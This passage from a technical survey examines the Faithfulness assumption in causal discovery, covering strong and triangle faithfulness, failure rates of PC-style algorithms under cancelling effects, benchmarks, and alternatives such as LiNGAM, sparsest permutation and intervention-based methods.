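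The convergence arguments for the causal razor offer limited help to someone with a finite sample. Lin's best methods are locally uniform, so at a suitable sample size they stay reliable if the true coefficients change slightly. But the range of coefficients that one sample size can cover shrinks to zero as the coefficients approach an exact cancellation, and a researcher does not know how close the true coefficients are to cancelling.

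### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency by strengthening Faithfulness. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, a Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every correlation and partial correlation that the graph does not require to be zero exceeds λ in absolute value. Faithfulness is the case λ = 0. In the pill example, setting λ to 0.05 rules out every direct effect from 0.15 to 0.25, whereas Faithfulness rules out only 0.20.

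For any λ above zero, algorithms such as PC are uniformly consistent without modification, and so is FCI when there are unmeasured common causes. The proof combines a finite number of tests, each of which becomes reliable at a known rate because no association it has to find is weaker than λ. A λ ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many cases.

Some values of λ are impossible for some graphs. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of a variable with three independent causes, which cannot all have correlations above 0.58 with it. The squares of such correlations add up to at most 1, so with a hundred independent causes at least one correlation must be 0.1 or less. In a field where most variables have many small causes, strong faithfulness with a useful λ is therefore false even if no causal paths cancel.

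To allow for small causes, Zhang and Spirtes also propose a weaker assumption, the k-Constraint. It requires every correlation or partial correlation between two directly connected variables to be at least k times the coefficient of the edge between them. This permits weak edges, but a strong edge must leave a noticeable association. When the direct effect of the pills is 0.25 and their correlation with thrombosis is 0.05, the ratio is 0.2, so the assumption holds for this pair only if k is 0.2 or less. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists who delete insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the rest causally are implicitly relying on something similar.

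Uniform consistency under the k-Constraint requires a more cautious algorithm. When an edge is real but weak, there may be too little evidence to direct the arrows that depend on it. Zhang and Spirtes therefore modify PC so that it returns "no conclusion" when certain correlations are below a threshold. They also prove that, in their main example, no method that always gives a definite answer, including score-based methods, can be uniformly consistent. Spirtes and Zhang later limited the assumption to triangles.

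Defenders of the measure-zero argument can extend it to strong faithfulness. For any smooth distribution over the coefficients and any chosen probability, there is a λ small enough that the excluded systems have less than that probability. But such a λ may be too small to be useful. Suppose each of the three coefficients in the pill graph is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and every noise term has variance 1. The chance that the correlation between pills and thrombosis is no larger than λ is then about 1.15λ. For λ = 0.05 this is about 6 per cent, and in about half of these cases the direct effect of the pills is larger than 0.2. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, λ has to be about 0.0087, and a correlation of that size takes about 100,000 cases to detect reliably.

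### How much strong faithfulness excludes

Larger graphs have many more associations that could be weak. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the space of coefficients strong faithfulness excludes, again with coefficients spread evenly from −1 to 1 and noise terms of variance 1. Strong faithfulness excludes points within some distance of each surface of exact cancellation, and that distance depends on λ. The excluded region therefore has volume, which grows with the number of surfaces and with how much they curve.

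They prove lower bounds for three families of graphs, with separate bounds for the part of strong faithfulness that concerns directly connected variables, which is the part the causal razor needs. For ten variables, these bounds give the following minimum shares of excluded systems:

| Shape of the graph | Edges | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 1% |
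| A single loop | 10 | 86% | 17% | 2% |
| One cause, eight intermediaries, one effect | 16 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

The loop here is a closed path in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In a tree, at most one route connects any two variables, so effects along different routes cannot cancel. The bound is the chance that at least one of nine coefficients is smaller than λ. Uhler and colleagues compare this to ordinary regression, which also misses variables with weak coefficients, so the figures for trees are not an argument against the causal razor in particular.

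The last row differs because holding the final effect fixed creates associations among its causes, which can offset the association between the first variable and any intermediary. This can happen in 1,016 ways, depending on which other intermediaries are also held fixed. These are in addition to the 16 coefficients that could themselves be weak.

Uhler and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, strong faithfulness failed in nearly all systems for λ = 0.1, in about 90 per cent for λ = 0.01 and in about 70 per cent for λ = 0.001. The part of the condition that covers only directly connected variables failed slightly less often. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80 per cent power takes about 78,500 cases, so most of these systems contain at least one association that few surveys are large enough to detect.

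They then repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This reduced the failures a great deal in trees and somewhat less in loops, but hardly changed them in dense graphs or in graphs with one cause, one effect and many intermediaries. Strong effects cancel each other in those graphs about as readily as weak ones, so a researcher cannot assume that PC overlooks only unimportant causes.

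The percentages are the share of systems that fail, not the share of edges that are wrong. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 associations. A system fails if even one association that should not be zero is too weak. PC tests only some of these associations, and missing one may remove only a single edge from its graph, so a failure rate of 90 per cent is compatible with a graph that is mostly right. The percentages do show how seldom a researcher can expect every edge to be right.

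They also depend on spreading the coefficients evenly. Uhler and colleagues say that a distribution with more coefficients near zero would raise them and one with more near −1 and 1 would lower them. The calculation used no data on real coefficients. For discrete variables, *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) makes similar calculations, with exact formulas in some cases.

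The results weaken the guarantee that Kalisch and Bühlmann had given for PC. Their theorem allows the number of variables to grow as any power of the sample size, provided that the weakest association does not shrink too fast and the number of neighbours is limited. They called these conditions "rather minimal". Uhler and colleagues, who include Bühlmann, found that if the coefficients are spread evenly, the condition on the weakest association is likely to hold only when the number of variables grows much more slowly. Even for trees, a sample a hundred times larger would support fewer than ten times as many variables. For graphs with one cause, one effect and many intermediaries, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

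The simulations in which 91 per cent of PC's edges were correct were also favourable to PC because every effect was positive. Kalisch and Bühlmann drew all their coefficients from the range 0.1 to 1, so different routes between two variables reinforced each other. PC therefore could not lose an edge in its first round because of a near-cancellation like the one in the pill example.

### Which weak edges do the most harm

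Researchers who want to estimate a causal effect often learn a graph first and then compute a confidence interval as if that graph were known to be right. If an edge is weak, the graph may well be wrong, and the interval then contains the true effect less often than it should. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, calculates how much longer the interval must be than the best one available to someone who knows the true graph, if it is to keep its stated coverage in every system considered.

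The answer depends on what the weak edge is needed for. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of a drug's dose on recovery, and blood pressure is associated with both. Either the dose changes blood pressure, or doctors choose the dose according to blood pressure. Each extra unit of the drug directly raises recovery by 0.2, the correlation between blood pressure and dose is 0.5, and the effect of blood pressure on recovery is 0.6. The drug's total effect is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 if the dose changes blood pressure, but only 0.2 if blood pressure determines the dose.

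A fourth variable, the doctor's prescribing habits, can show whether the dose changes blood pressure or blood pressure influences the dose. Some doctors prescribe higher doses than others, for reasons unrelated to the patient. If the dose changes blood pressure, these habits will be associated with blood pressure. If blood pressure influences the dose, the dose is a collider, and the habits will be independent of blood pressure.

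Now suppose that doctors' habits hardly affect the dose. The researcher will find no association between habits and blood pressure in either case, so she cannot tell whether the drug's effect is 0.2 or 0.5. Zhao calls such a weak edge malignant. An honest confidence interval has to include both values, so it stays about 0.3 long however many cases she collects. If she knew the graph, her interval would be roughly 0.04 long with 10,000 cases and 0.004 long with a million. The ratio between the two lengths grows in proportion to √n, which is why Zhao finds that a malignant edge lengthens the interval by a factor of at least this order.

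If the weak edge is instead the one between dose and blood pressure, it is benign. With a correlation of 0.01, the two graphs give nearly the same total effect for the drug, 0.206 and 0.2. The extra length an honest interval needs stays within a fixed factor as the sample grows, and often it needs none. Zhao examined every combination of a graph on five variables and a benign weak edge within the scope of the theory, and in 8,186 of the 8,426 cases an honest interval needed no extra length in large samples. Picking one graph and reporting its interval can still give too little coverage at a benign edge, whatever significance level the researcher uses to pick the graph.

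The factor of √n applies only if she reports a single interval. She could instead report a short interval around 0.2 and another around 0.5. Zhao proves that combining the intervals from all candidate graphs is honest and increases the total length by at most a fixed factor. She would then have two precise answers and no way to choose between them, which seems to describe what she knows more accurately than one long interval that includes 0.35.

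Zhao's results concern linear Gaussian systems close to a typical system with one edge missing. They assume that the researcher knows a set of possible edges that includes all the true ones, that the outcome affects none of the other variables, and that a form of triangle-faithfulness already rules out the closest cancellations. Uncertainty about weak edges can therefore matter a great deal even where strong effects do not nearly cancel. The doctors' habits in the example have almost no influence on anything, but missing their association with blood pressure matters because the direction of another arrow depends on that association, just as the direction between pregnancy and thrombosis depended on the weak association of pills with thrombosis.

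### Programs tested on simulated cancellations

Recent benchmarks build cancellations into simulated data and count the resulting mistakes. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten programs for analyzing time series, such as repeated readings from several sensors. It covers 33 ways of violating the usual assumptions, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs.

Three of the violations concern Faithfulness. In two of them, a variable X affects Y directly and through a third variable M:

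M = 2vX + noise

Y = (d − v)X + 0.5M + noise

Here v is a random number between 0.3 and 0.5. When the first equation is substituted into the second, the two terms in v cancel, so the overall effect of X on Y is d. Stein and colleagues lower d from 0.2 to 0 in steps of 0.05, so the fourth level resembles the pill example with a direct effect of 0.25. The effects occur at the same time step in one version and are delayed in the other. In the third violation, all the coefficients become weaker, from between 0.12 and 0.24 at the first level to between 0.03 and 0.05 at the last, and no routes cancel. Stein and colleagues tried each violation on 8,000 series, each with 250 or 1,000 time steps.

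Stein and colleagues summarise each program's robustness as its average error over all 33 violations, so lower is better. For delayed effects, the best program scored 0.41. PCMCI, an adaptation of PC to time series, scored 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.58 of a baseline that looks for strong correlations between the series. This is a poor result for a program that applies the causal razor, but the average also covers measurement errors, missing data, hidden common causes and many other violations, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from cancellation. Stein and colleagues also set the levels of severity separately for each violation, so their results can't show whether cancellation is worse than, say, measurement error.

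Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, give separate figures for exact cancellation. They compared PC and GES with newer programs that search for a graph by continuous optimisation, including NOTEARS and DAGMA. In the main linear experiment, each system had ten variables and 2,000 cases. Wherever one variable affected another both directly and through a third, they adjusted the coefficients so that the two routes cancelled. The table gives the average number of edges one would have to add, remove or reverse to obtain the true graph. In the last column, no routes cancel, but every variable has been rescaled to variance 1.

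| Program | No violation | Exact cancellation | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.1 | 26.7 |

Exact cancellation added an average of 1.5 errors for PC and 4 for GES. These differences are smaller than the usual variation between datasets, and each condition had only ten datasets. With nonlinear effects, PC made fewer errors under cancellation, 15.4 instead of 17.1. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of the graphs, whose structure becomes easier to infer when some effects cancel.

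The experiment does not show that cancellation hardly matters, because PC already made more than twelve errors when Faithfulness held and so had fewer correct edges left to lose. Exact cancellation cannot have caused those errors. Near-cancellation may have caused some of them, but the experiment did not separate it from other causes. Yi and colleagues also chose the best settings for each program on each dataset, which a researcher who does not know the true graph cannot do.

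The newer programs' low error rates under cancellation depend on a feature of the simulated data. In such data, variances tend to increase along the direction of the arrows, which reveals the causal order. When rescaling removed this clue, NOTEARS and DAGMA made more errors than PC. Real variables come in arbitrary units, such as kilograms or pounds, so their variances are seldom a reliable guide to causal order. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence that these programs could replace the causal razor in practice.

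### What experiments could measure

None of these studies measures how often real causes lack a detectable association with their effects. The benchmarks contain as many cancellations as their designers put in, and the volumes that Uhler and colleagues calculated depend on an assumed distribution of coefficients. Stein and colleagues mention that real datasets with known causes are scarce, which is one obstacle to measuring this.

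Researchers could find the missing figure by establishing through experiments that one variable affects another, then checking whether the two are associated in non-experimental data. This is straightforward for drugs whose benefit is hidden because doctors give them mainly to the sickest patients. Comparing many randomised trials with hospital records would show how often a drug's benefit is hidden in this way.

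Routes that cancel are harder to find because an ordinary experiment measures their sum. In the pill example with a direct effect of 0.25, the overall effect in a randomized trial of the pill would be 0.05. This is no larger than the association in the survey, so the trial would need about as many cases to detect it. The experimenters would have to hold pregnancy fixed to uncover the direct effect.

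Genetic screens that disable many genes one at a time have the same limitation when other genes compensate, as they do for *egfl7* in zebrafish. Experimenters would have to disable genes in pairs or larger groups, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with a thousand genes forming nearly 500,000 pairs.

Researchers often test a possible cause because they have already seen an association, so the causes they confirm will tend to be ones the causal razor would have kept. A fair count would have to choose the variables for experiment without looking at their associations first.

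## Detecting failures and doing without the principle

Nobody has measured how often real causes lack a detectable association with their effects, so anyone who relies on the causal razor has to assume that this is rare. They could assume less if they could tell from the data when the razor had failed, or if a program could work with a weaker rule.

### Failures that the data can reveal

Faithfulness relates the probabilities to the true graph, but Zhang and Spirtes showed in 2008 that part of it can be tested without knowing that graph. If the Markov condition and Faithfulness both hold, some graph must entail exactly the independences in the data. So if the Markov condition holds and no graph entails exactly those independences, Faithfulness has failed. Zhang and Spirtes call such a failure detectable. A failure is undetectable if the probabilities are unfaithful to the true graph but faithful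 to a false one.

On its three variables, the pill example is undetectable, because the false graph B → P ← T is faithful to the data.

For a detectable failure, Zhang and Spirtes use a story by the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left hand instead. The bite (X) affects which hand he uses (Y), and pressing the button affects whether a building explodes (Z), but it makes no difference which hand presses it. The true graph is X → Y → Z, yet X and Z are independent both outright and given Y. No graph entails exactly these two independences:

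| Graph | Why it does not fit faithfully |
|---|---|
| Y is the middle of a chain or a common cause | Does not entail that X and Z are independent outright |
| Y is a collider | Does not entail that X and Z are independent given Y |
| X – Y or Y – Z is missing | Entails an independence that does not hold |
| All three pairs joined | Entails no independence |

The causal razor holds in this story because the bite has no direct effect on the explosion. Only orientation-faithfulness fails, and Zhang and Spirtes prove that such failures are always detectable if the razor holds. Suppose the true graph has edges X – Y and Y – Z but no edge between X and Z. By the Markov condition, X and Z are independent given some set of variables, which excludes Y if Y is a collider and includes Y otherwise. Orientation-faithfulness fails exactly when both kinds of set exist. A researcher can look for them without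 knowing whether Y is a collider.

### Cancellation within a triangle

Some failures of the causal razor itself are detectable too, such as the case in which a bell rings when two fair coins match. Zhang and Spirtes also show that cancellation can become detectable when the data include one more variable. Suppose pregnancy causes thrombosis only by slowing blood flow. Let pregnancy have an effect of −0.8 on blood flow, and blood flow an effect of −0.5 on thrombosis. The pill's effect through pregnancy is then (−0.5)(−0.8)(−0.5) = −0.2, which cancels its direct effect of 0.2 as before.

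PC deletes the edge between pills and thrombosis and outputs the chain pills – pregnancy – blood flow – thrombosis. This chain implies that pills and thrombosis are independent given pregnancy, but their partial correlation is 0.18, which a test would probably detect with about 240 cases. No other graph on these four variables fits faithfully either.

The original pill graph is a triangle, and placing blood flow between pregnancy and thrombosis breaks it. Zhang and Spirtes prove that this is the general pattern. Given the Markov condition and SGS-minimality, every undetectable failure of Faithfulness violates a condition they call triangle-faithfulness. It requires the following of any three variables X, Y and Z that are all joined to each other in the true graph:

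- If Y is not a collider on the path X – Y – Z, then X and Z are dependent given every set that leaves Y out.
- If Y is a collider on that path, then X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y.

The pill example violates the first clause. Pregnancy is not a collider on the path from pills to thrombosis, yet pills and thrombosis are independent when nothing is held fixed.

The proof starts from a false graph to which the distribution is faithful. This graph entails more independences than the true graph, so it must lack one of the true edges. SGS-minimality rules out its being the true graph with some arrows deleted, so some triple must be a collider in one graph and not in the other. The proof then shows that the true graph has an edge closing this triple into a triangle.

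The theorem greatly reduces what a defender of Faithfulness has to justify. Tests can detect failures such as intransitive chains and the coins and bell, so she only has to argue that effects rarely cancel within triangles. Zhang and Spirtes add that the simplicity defence covers only this part. A faithful graph, if one exists, is simpler than any other graph that fits, but preferring simple graphs gives no reason to expect that a faithful one exists.

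The theorem is a weaker answer to the objection from regulated systems. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a furnace that affects the temperature soon afterwards but has no effect on the temperature much later. That failure is detectable because the furnace has no direct connection to the later temperature. But when the variables are outdoor influence, heating and room temperature, each is directly connected to the other two, forming a triangle. The false graph that PC produces is then faithful to the data, so the failure is undetectable. Zhang and Spirtes acknowledge that Hoover's case of economic control is an exception to their view that undetectable failures are unlikely.

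Even in a triangle, cancelling effects can be detected if the data include another cause of the effect. Suppose a clotting disorder, unrelated to pills and pregnancy, also causes thrombosis. PC then finds a collider at pregnancy, which requires an arrow from thrombosis to pregnancy, and another at thrombosis, which requires an arrow from pregnancy to thrombosis. No causal graph can contain both arrows. But an unmeasured common cause of pregnancy and thrombosis would produce the same pattern of independences, so a researcher can conclude that effects have cancelled only after ruling that out.

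### How far weaker assumptions can go

Zhang and Spirtes (2016) compare a series of assumptions weaker than Faithfulness. When a distribution has a faithful graph, these assumptions narrow the candidate graphs as much as Faithfulness does, and they also apply to some distributions that have none. Three versions of the pill example show how the assumptions differ. In each, pills and thrombosis are independent only because the effects along two routes cancel.

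| True system | Faithfulness | Adjacency-faithfulness | SGS-minimality and triangle-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills act through a clotting chemical and through pregnancy | Fails, detectably | Holds | Both hold |
| Pills act directly and through pregnancy, which acts through blood flow | Fails, detectably | Fails, detectably | Both hold |
| Pills act directly and through pregnancy, which acts directly | Fails, undetectably | Fails, undetectably | Triangle-faithfulness fails, undetectably |

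In the blood flow example, SGS-minimality and triangle-faithfulness are enough to recover all four true edges and the direction of the two edges into thrombosis. But a program that relies on them runs more slowly than PC and needs larger samples, because it cannot delete an edge on the basis of a single independence. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* restores uniform consistency by applying the k-Constraint within triangles.

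Zhalama and colleagues encoded several assumptions weaker than Faithfulness in a logic solver. Under Faithfulness, test errors often produce constraints that no graph can satisfy, so the solver has to drop some of them. In simulations, the weaker assumptions produced far fewer such conflicts and substantially shortened solving time. But they do not help with undetectable failures. In the pill example, they all lead to the false graph, as Faithfulness does.

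### Repairs that keep or loosen the razor

Conservative PC, by Ramsey and colleagues, deletes edges exactly as PC does and so relies fully on the causal razor. Unlike PC, it then tests, for each unshielded triple X – Y – Z, whether X and Z are independent given each subset of X's neighbours and each subset of Z's neighbours. If none of the sets that separate X and Z contains Y, it reports a collider. If all of them contain Y, it reports a non-collider, and otherwise it marks the triple as ambiguous. In the dog-bite story it keeps both edges and leaves their directions undecided.

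This caution also helps when Faithfulness holds but PC fails to detect a weak association between X and Z and so misclassifies the non-collider Y as a collider. Conservative PC makes this error only if it also finds X and Z associated given Y. Since they are independent given Y, that would take a false rejection of independence, and the significance level limits how often that happens. In simulations with faithful distributions, Ramsey and colleagues found conservative PC significantly more accurate than PC and almost as fast.

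The sparsest permutation method, by Garvesh Raskutti and Caroline Uhler (2018), relies on a weaker form of the razor. For every possible order of the variables, it builds a graph by drawing an edge from an earlier variable to a later one unless the two are independent given all the other variables that precede the later one. It reports the graph with the fewest edges. The method finds the true equivalence class if every fitting graph outside that class has more edges, a condition that is a version of frugality.

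With the Nobel Prize data, the method keeps the edge between intelligence and schooling that the causal razor would delete. In the pill example, the two orders that put pregnancy last give graphs with two edges and the other four give graphs with three, so the method reports the same false graph as PC. The blood flow example produces a tie, because the true graph has four edges and so does another graph that fits, in which thrombosis affects blood flow and blood flow affects pregnancy. Triangle-faithfulness would exclude this second graph.

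Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so GRaSP (Lam et al., 2022) starts from one order and rearranges it step by step, looking for orders that give fewer edges. It can handle more than a hundred variables, including in dense graphs, and its loosest version relies on weaker assumptions than Faithfulness.

Alexander Marx, Arthur Gretton and Joris Mooij addressed causes that act only jointly, like the two coins. Their condition allows a variable to be independent of a direct cause, as long as it depends on that cause and one other variable taken together. A program based on this condition tests candidates in pairs as well as one at a time, so it has 4,950 pairs to test for a hundred candidates. It would still miss three coins if the bell rang only for an even number of heads, because any two of the coins are then independent of the bell. The program recovers a variable's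 Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the pill example, the blanket of thrombosis is the same in the true graph and the false one.

PC deletes an edge unless a test finds an association. In 2024 Daniel Malinsky proposed reversing this burden of proof, so that the method deletes an edge only if a test can rule out any association stronger than a threshold the researcher chooses. This tends to produce denser graphs. Malinsky recommends the method for researchers who want to estimate a causal effect from the graph, since a wrongly deleted edge may lead them to adjust for the wrong variables.

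The version of the pill example with a correlation of 0.05 shows the trade-off. Let there be 500 cases, a threshold of 0.1 and tests at the 5 per cent level:

| True correlation | PC deletes the edge | Reversed test deletes the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% of samples | 26% of samples |
| 0 | 95% of samples | 45% of samples |

With a threshold of 0.05, the reversed test could not delete any edge at this sample size. It needs about 3,400 cases for an 80 per cent chance of deleting an edge between two independent variables. The method gives the causal razor a safer default in small samples, but it protects only edges whose association exceeds the threshold whichever variables are held fixed. If the cancellation is exact, it will still delete the edge once the sample is large enough.

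### Using the shape of the noise

A program that uses more than the pattern of independences can do better. LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Kun Zhang (2022), in *Computational causal discovery*, explains it with atmospheric pressure (X) and the reading of a barometer (Y). Scale both to variance 1, and let

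Y = dX + U

where the noise U is independent of X. A regression of Y on X leaves the residual U, which is independent of X. A regression of X on Y leaves the residual

X − dY = (1 − d²)X − dU

The residual from regressing X on Y is uncorrelated with Y, but both are linear combinations of X and the noise U. By a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich, two such combinations can be independent only if the variables they share are Gaussian. If the noise is not Gaussian, the residual is therefore independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on the cause.

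The same reasoning solves the pill example. Let e₁ be the noise in pregnancy and e₂ the noise in thrombosis. When the pill's two routes cancel, T = 0.4e₁ + e₂, so pills and thrombosis are fully independent even with non-Gaussian noise. Under the false graph B → P ← T, pregnancy's residual would be 0.88e₁ − 0.3e₂, which shares both noise terms with thrombosis and so cannot be independent of it. LiNGAM therefore rejects this graph and finds the order pills, pregnancy, thrombosis. It then regresses thrombosis on the other two variables, finds coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4, and keeps both edges into thrombosis.

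LiNGAM still leaves out an edge if its coefficient is zero when all earlier variables are held fixed. This omission requires only SGS-minimality, which follows from the interventionist definition of a direct cause under mild conditions. LiNGAM therefore replaces the causal razor instead of repairing it, but it has to assume that causal relationships are linear and that the noise is non-Gaussian. Both assumptions are largely testable. Some such restriction is essential, because without one a researcher could write either of two variables as a function of the other and an independent noise term.

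The absence of unmeasured common causes is much harder to check. In an example of Zhang's, food consumption (W) and physical activity (A) are unmeasured, lifestyle is X and mortality risk is Y. With coefficients chosen to cancel, the system could be

X = A + 0.5W

Y = 0.5X − 0.5A + 0.75W

Substitution gives Y = W, so X = 0.5Y + A. Lifestyle affects mortality risk, but LiNGAM outputs a model in which mortality risk affects lifestyle. To avoid such errors, Zhang proposes two assumptions. Every measured variable must have some noise of its own, and every unmeasured variable, including the noise terms, must have a nonzero total effect on everything downstream of it. The second assumption again rules out cancellation, and the pill example violates it because the pill's total effect on thrombosis is zero.

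Zhang and Spirtes gave other reasons in 2016 for continuing to use programs based on independences. They knew of no alternative that could handle as many Gaussian or categorical variables in a reasonable time, and genetic networks can contain thousands of variables. Versions of methods like LiNGAM that allow for unmeasured common causes had needed large samples and had worked only for a small number of variables.

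### Starting from interventions

Researchers usually learn the edges from non-experimental data and use experiments only to find their directions. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, use experiments to find the edges as well. In their algorithm, an experimenter first changes each variable alone and records which others respond. In the pill example, changing pill use affects pregnancy, and changing pregnancy affects thrombosis. Changing pill use does not affect thrombosis, because its direct effect and its effect through pregnancy cancel. The algorithm still adds an edge from pills to thrombosis provisionally, since pills can reach thrombosis through pregnancy. The experimenter then changes pill use again while holding pregnancy fixed, and the algorithm keeps the edge because thrombosis responds.

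The algorithm needs an assumption called intervention-immediacy faithfulness. If an edge is the only directed path from a cause to an effect, or the experimenter has blocked all the others by fixing variables on them, changing the cause must change the effect. The assumption still allows effects along different paths to cancel. The coins and bell violate it, because forcing one coin to land heads leaves the bell ringing half the time. The algorithm's first step would find no response to either coin, so the algorithm would never add the edges.

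In linear systems, the version of the assumption needed for finite samples requires only that every coefficient exceed some λ in absolute value. In the earlier graph with one cause, eight intermediaries and one effect, suppose the coefficients are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. For λ = 0.01, this requirement excludes about 15 per cent of systems, whereas strong faithfulness excludes over 99.9 per cent. The two thresholds apply to slightly different quantities, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

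With n variables, the algorithm may have to fix up to n − 1 of them at once. Mazaheri and colleagues also give a version for experimenters who can intervene on at most k variables at a time. With k = 1, this version cannot distinguish the chain pills → pregnancy → thrombosis from the same chain with a direct edge from pills to thrombosis. In general, it may report an extra edge between two variables if separating them requires fixing k or more others.

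They tested this version on 30 random systems with ten variables and about 25 edges each. With no limit on k and very strong interventions, it made about four errors per graph. In tests with cancelling paths, the two programs that rely on independences made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new algorithm recovered most of the structure. With weak interventions it had no clear advantage. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm because it could request extra experiments on chosen combinations of variables, while the other programs received only experiments on single variables.

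This method replaces an assumption about associations with one close to the definition of a direct cause, so it is the most convincing substitute in systems where experimenters can disable several parts at once, such as cells. It does not help an economist or epidemiologist who has only observational records. For such data, Mazaheri and colleagues recommend methods based on independences.

### Learning from past trials

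Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, keep the idea behind the causal razor but replace its yes-or-no rule with a sliding scale. They ask only whether a treatment and an outcome have unmeasured common causes that would distort an estimate of the treatment's effect.

Doris Entner, Patrik Hoyer and Spirtes had earlier answered this question with a method that assumes Faithfulness. Suppose that doctors' prescribing habits are associated with recovery, but are independent of it once the treatment is held fixed. From this, they conclude that treatment and recovery have no unmeasured common cause. If they had one, treatment would be a collider, and holding it fixed would make the habits associated with recovery.

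That conclusion can be wrong if differences between patients cancel. Suppose that severity of illness is unmeasured, and that the treated patients divide as follows:

| Treated patients of | Mild and recovered | Severe and recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who prescribe often | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| Doctors who prescribe rarely | 25% | 35% | 60% |

Habits and recovery are independent among treated patients only because two differences of 20 percentage points cancel out. The first naturalness principle limits such cancellation. If the visible difference is at most ε, the hidden differences can be at most c(ε), where c is an unknown function that shrinks as ε does. The second principle says that if the link between habits and severity is weak among patients with the same treatment, and habits strongly affect treatment, then the link must also be fairly weak among all patients.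 Together the principles limit how far unmeasured causes can distort the estimate, so the method reports a range for the treatment's effect.

Soares and colleagues estimate the limiting functions from similar problems for which randomised trials exist. If trials in other hospitals reveal large hidden offsets behind weak associations, the ranges for a new hospital widen. Faithfulness corresponds roughly to the special case c(0) = 0, with no limit on c(ε) for ε > 0. The naturalness assumption can therefore be weaker than Faithfulness at exact independence and still support conclusions from near-independence, where Faithfulness implies nothing.

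This is the only proposal here that would use evidence about how often associations are misleading in a given field. It requires suitable trials and a judgement about which problems are similar enough to learn from. It also assumes that nobody chose treatments to break the association between habits and recovery. Experts can rate how likely such tuning is, and the method allows larger hidden offsets when the rating is higher. A regulated system would get a high rating, so the method would give wide ranges where the causal razor is least reliable.

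### Assumptions preferred by convention

Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers have no shared standard for choosing among these assumptions. Their main example is covariance-faithfulness, which requires partial correlations to be zero exactly where the graph entails independence. It lets a program find the right equivalence class from correlations alone, even when some effects are nonlinear. For example, it holds in a chain where X₂ depends on the cube of X₁ and the noise in X₃ multiplies X₂. Yet researchers have studied it much less than Faithfulness.

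Two counterexamples support the claim that neither condition implies the other. In one, X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but dependent, which violates only covariance-faithfulness. A program that tests correlations deletes the edge between X₂ and X₃ and outputs X₂ → X₁ ← X₃, reversing both arrows from X₁. LiNGAM would recover the true graph because the noise is not Gaussian.

In the other counterexample, X₂ determines only the sign of the noise in X₃:

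X₃ = −3 + [1 if X₁ > 0] + sign(X₂) · N₃

N₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Kugler and colleagues count this as a failure of Faithfulness alone, since X₂ and X₃ have a partial correlation of −0.13 given X₁. But setting X₂ by experiment while holding X₁ fixed would not change the probabilities of X₃. X₂ is therefore not a direct cause of X₃ on the interventionist definition, and deleting the edge, as the causal razor requires, is correct. Kugler and colleagues keep the edge because they also count counterfactual differences. For a given value of N₃, a different X₂ could have produced a different X₃.

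The partial correlation comes from the non-linear effects of X₁ and would be the same if X₂ had no influence on X₃. On the interventionist definition, this example therefore also has a faithful graph. It violates only covariance-faithfulness, so it does not show that the two conditions are independent of each other.

They also challenge the way researchers compare programs. On simulated datasets with 1,000 cases and 20 or 50 variables, they tested three programs that rely on different clues. FLOP searches for the graph with the best Bayesian information criterion score. DirectLiNGAM is a version of LiNGAM, and VarSortRegress orders variables by their variance before fitting regressions.

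| Simulated systems | Result |
|---|---|
| Random graphs with non-Gaussian noise | FLOP makes fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM |
| Chains without colliders | DirectLiNGAM does better, because FLOP finds the right edges but directs them at random |
| Increasingly dense random graphs | FLOP gets much worse, the other two stay stable |
| Noise increasingly close to Gaussian | DirectLiNGAM fails, the other two stay stable |
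| Chains with increasingly strong effects | VarSortRegress improves, the other two stay stable |

FLOP does well on the random graphs because most belong to small equivalence classes, which leave few edge directions to guess. When the true graph was dense, a longer search found wrong graphs that scored at least as well as the true one. Kugler and colleagues relate this to strong faithfulness, since a variable with many causes tends to have weak partial correlations with each of them.

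The ranking also depends on how one counts errors. In one set of graphs, FLOP got more edges right, but DirectLiNGAM's graphs were a better guide to which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. A common way of preventing variances from revealing the causal order in a benchmark also weakens effects, which brings the systems closer to violating Faithfulness. A program that relies on the causal razor can therefore score well or badly depending on choices that benchmark designers seldom defend.

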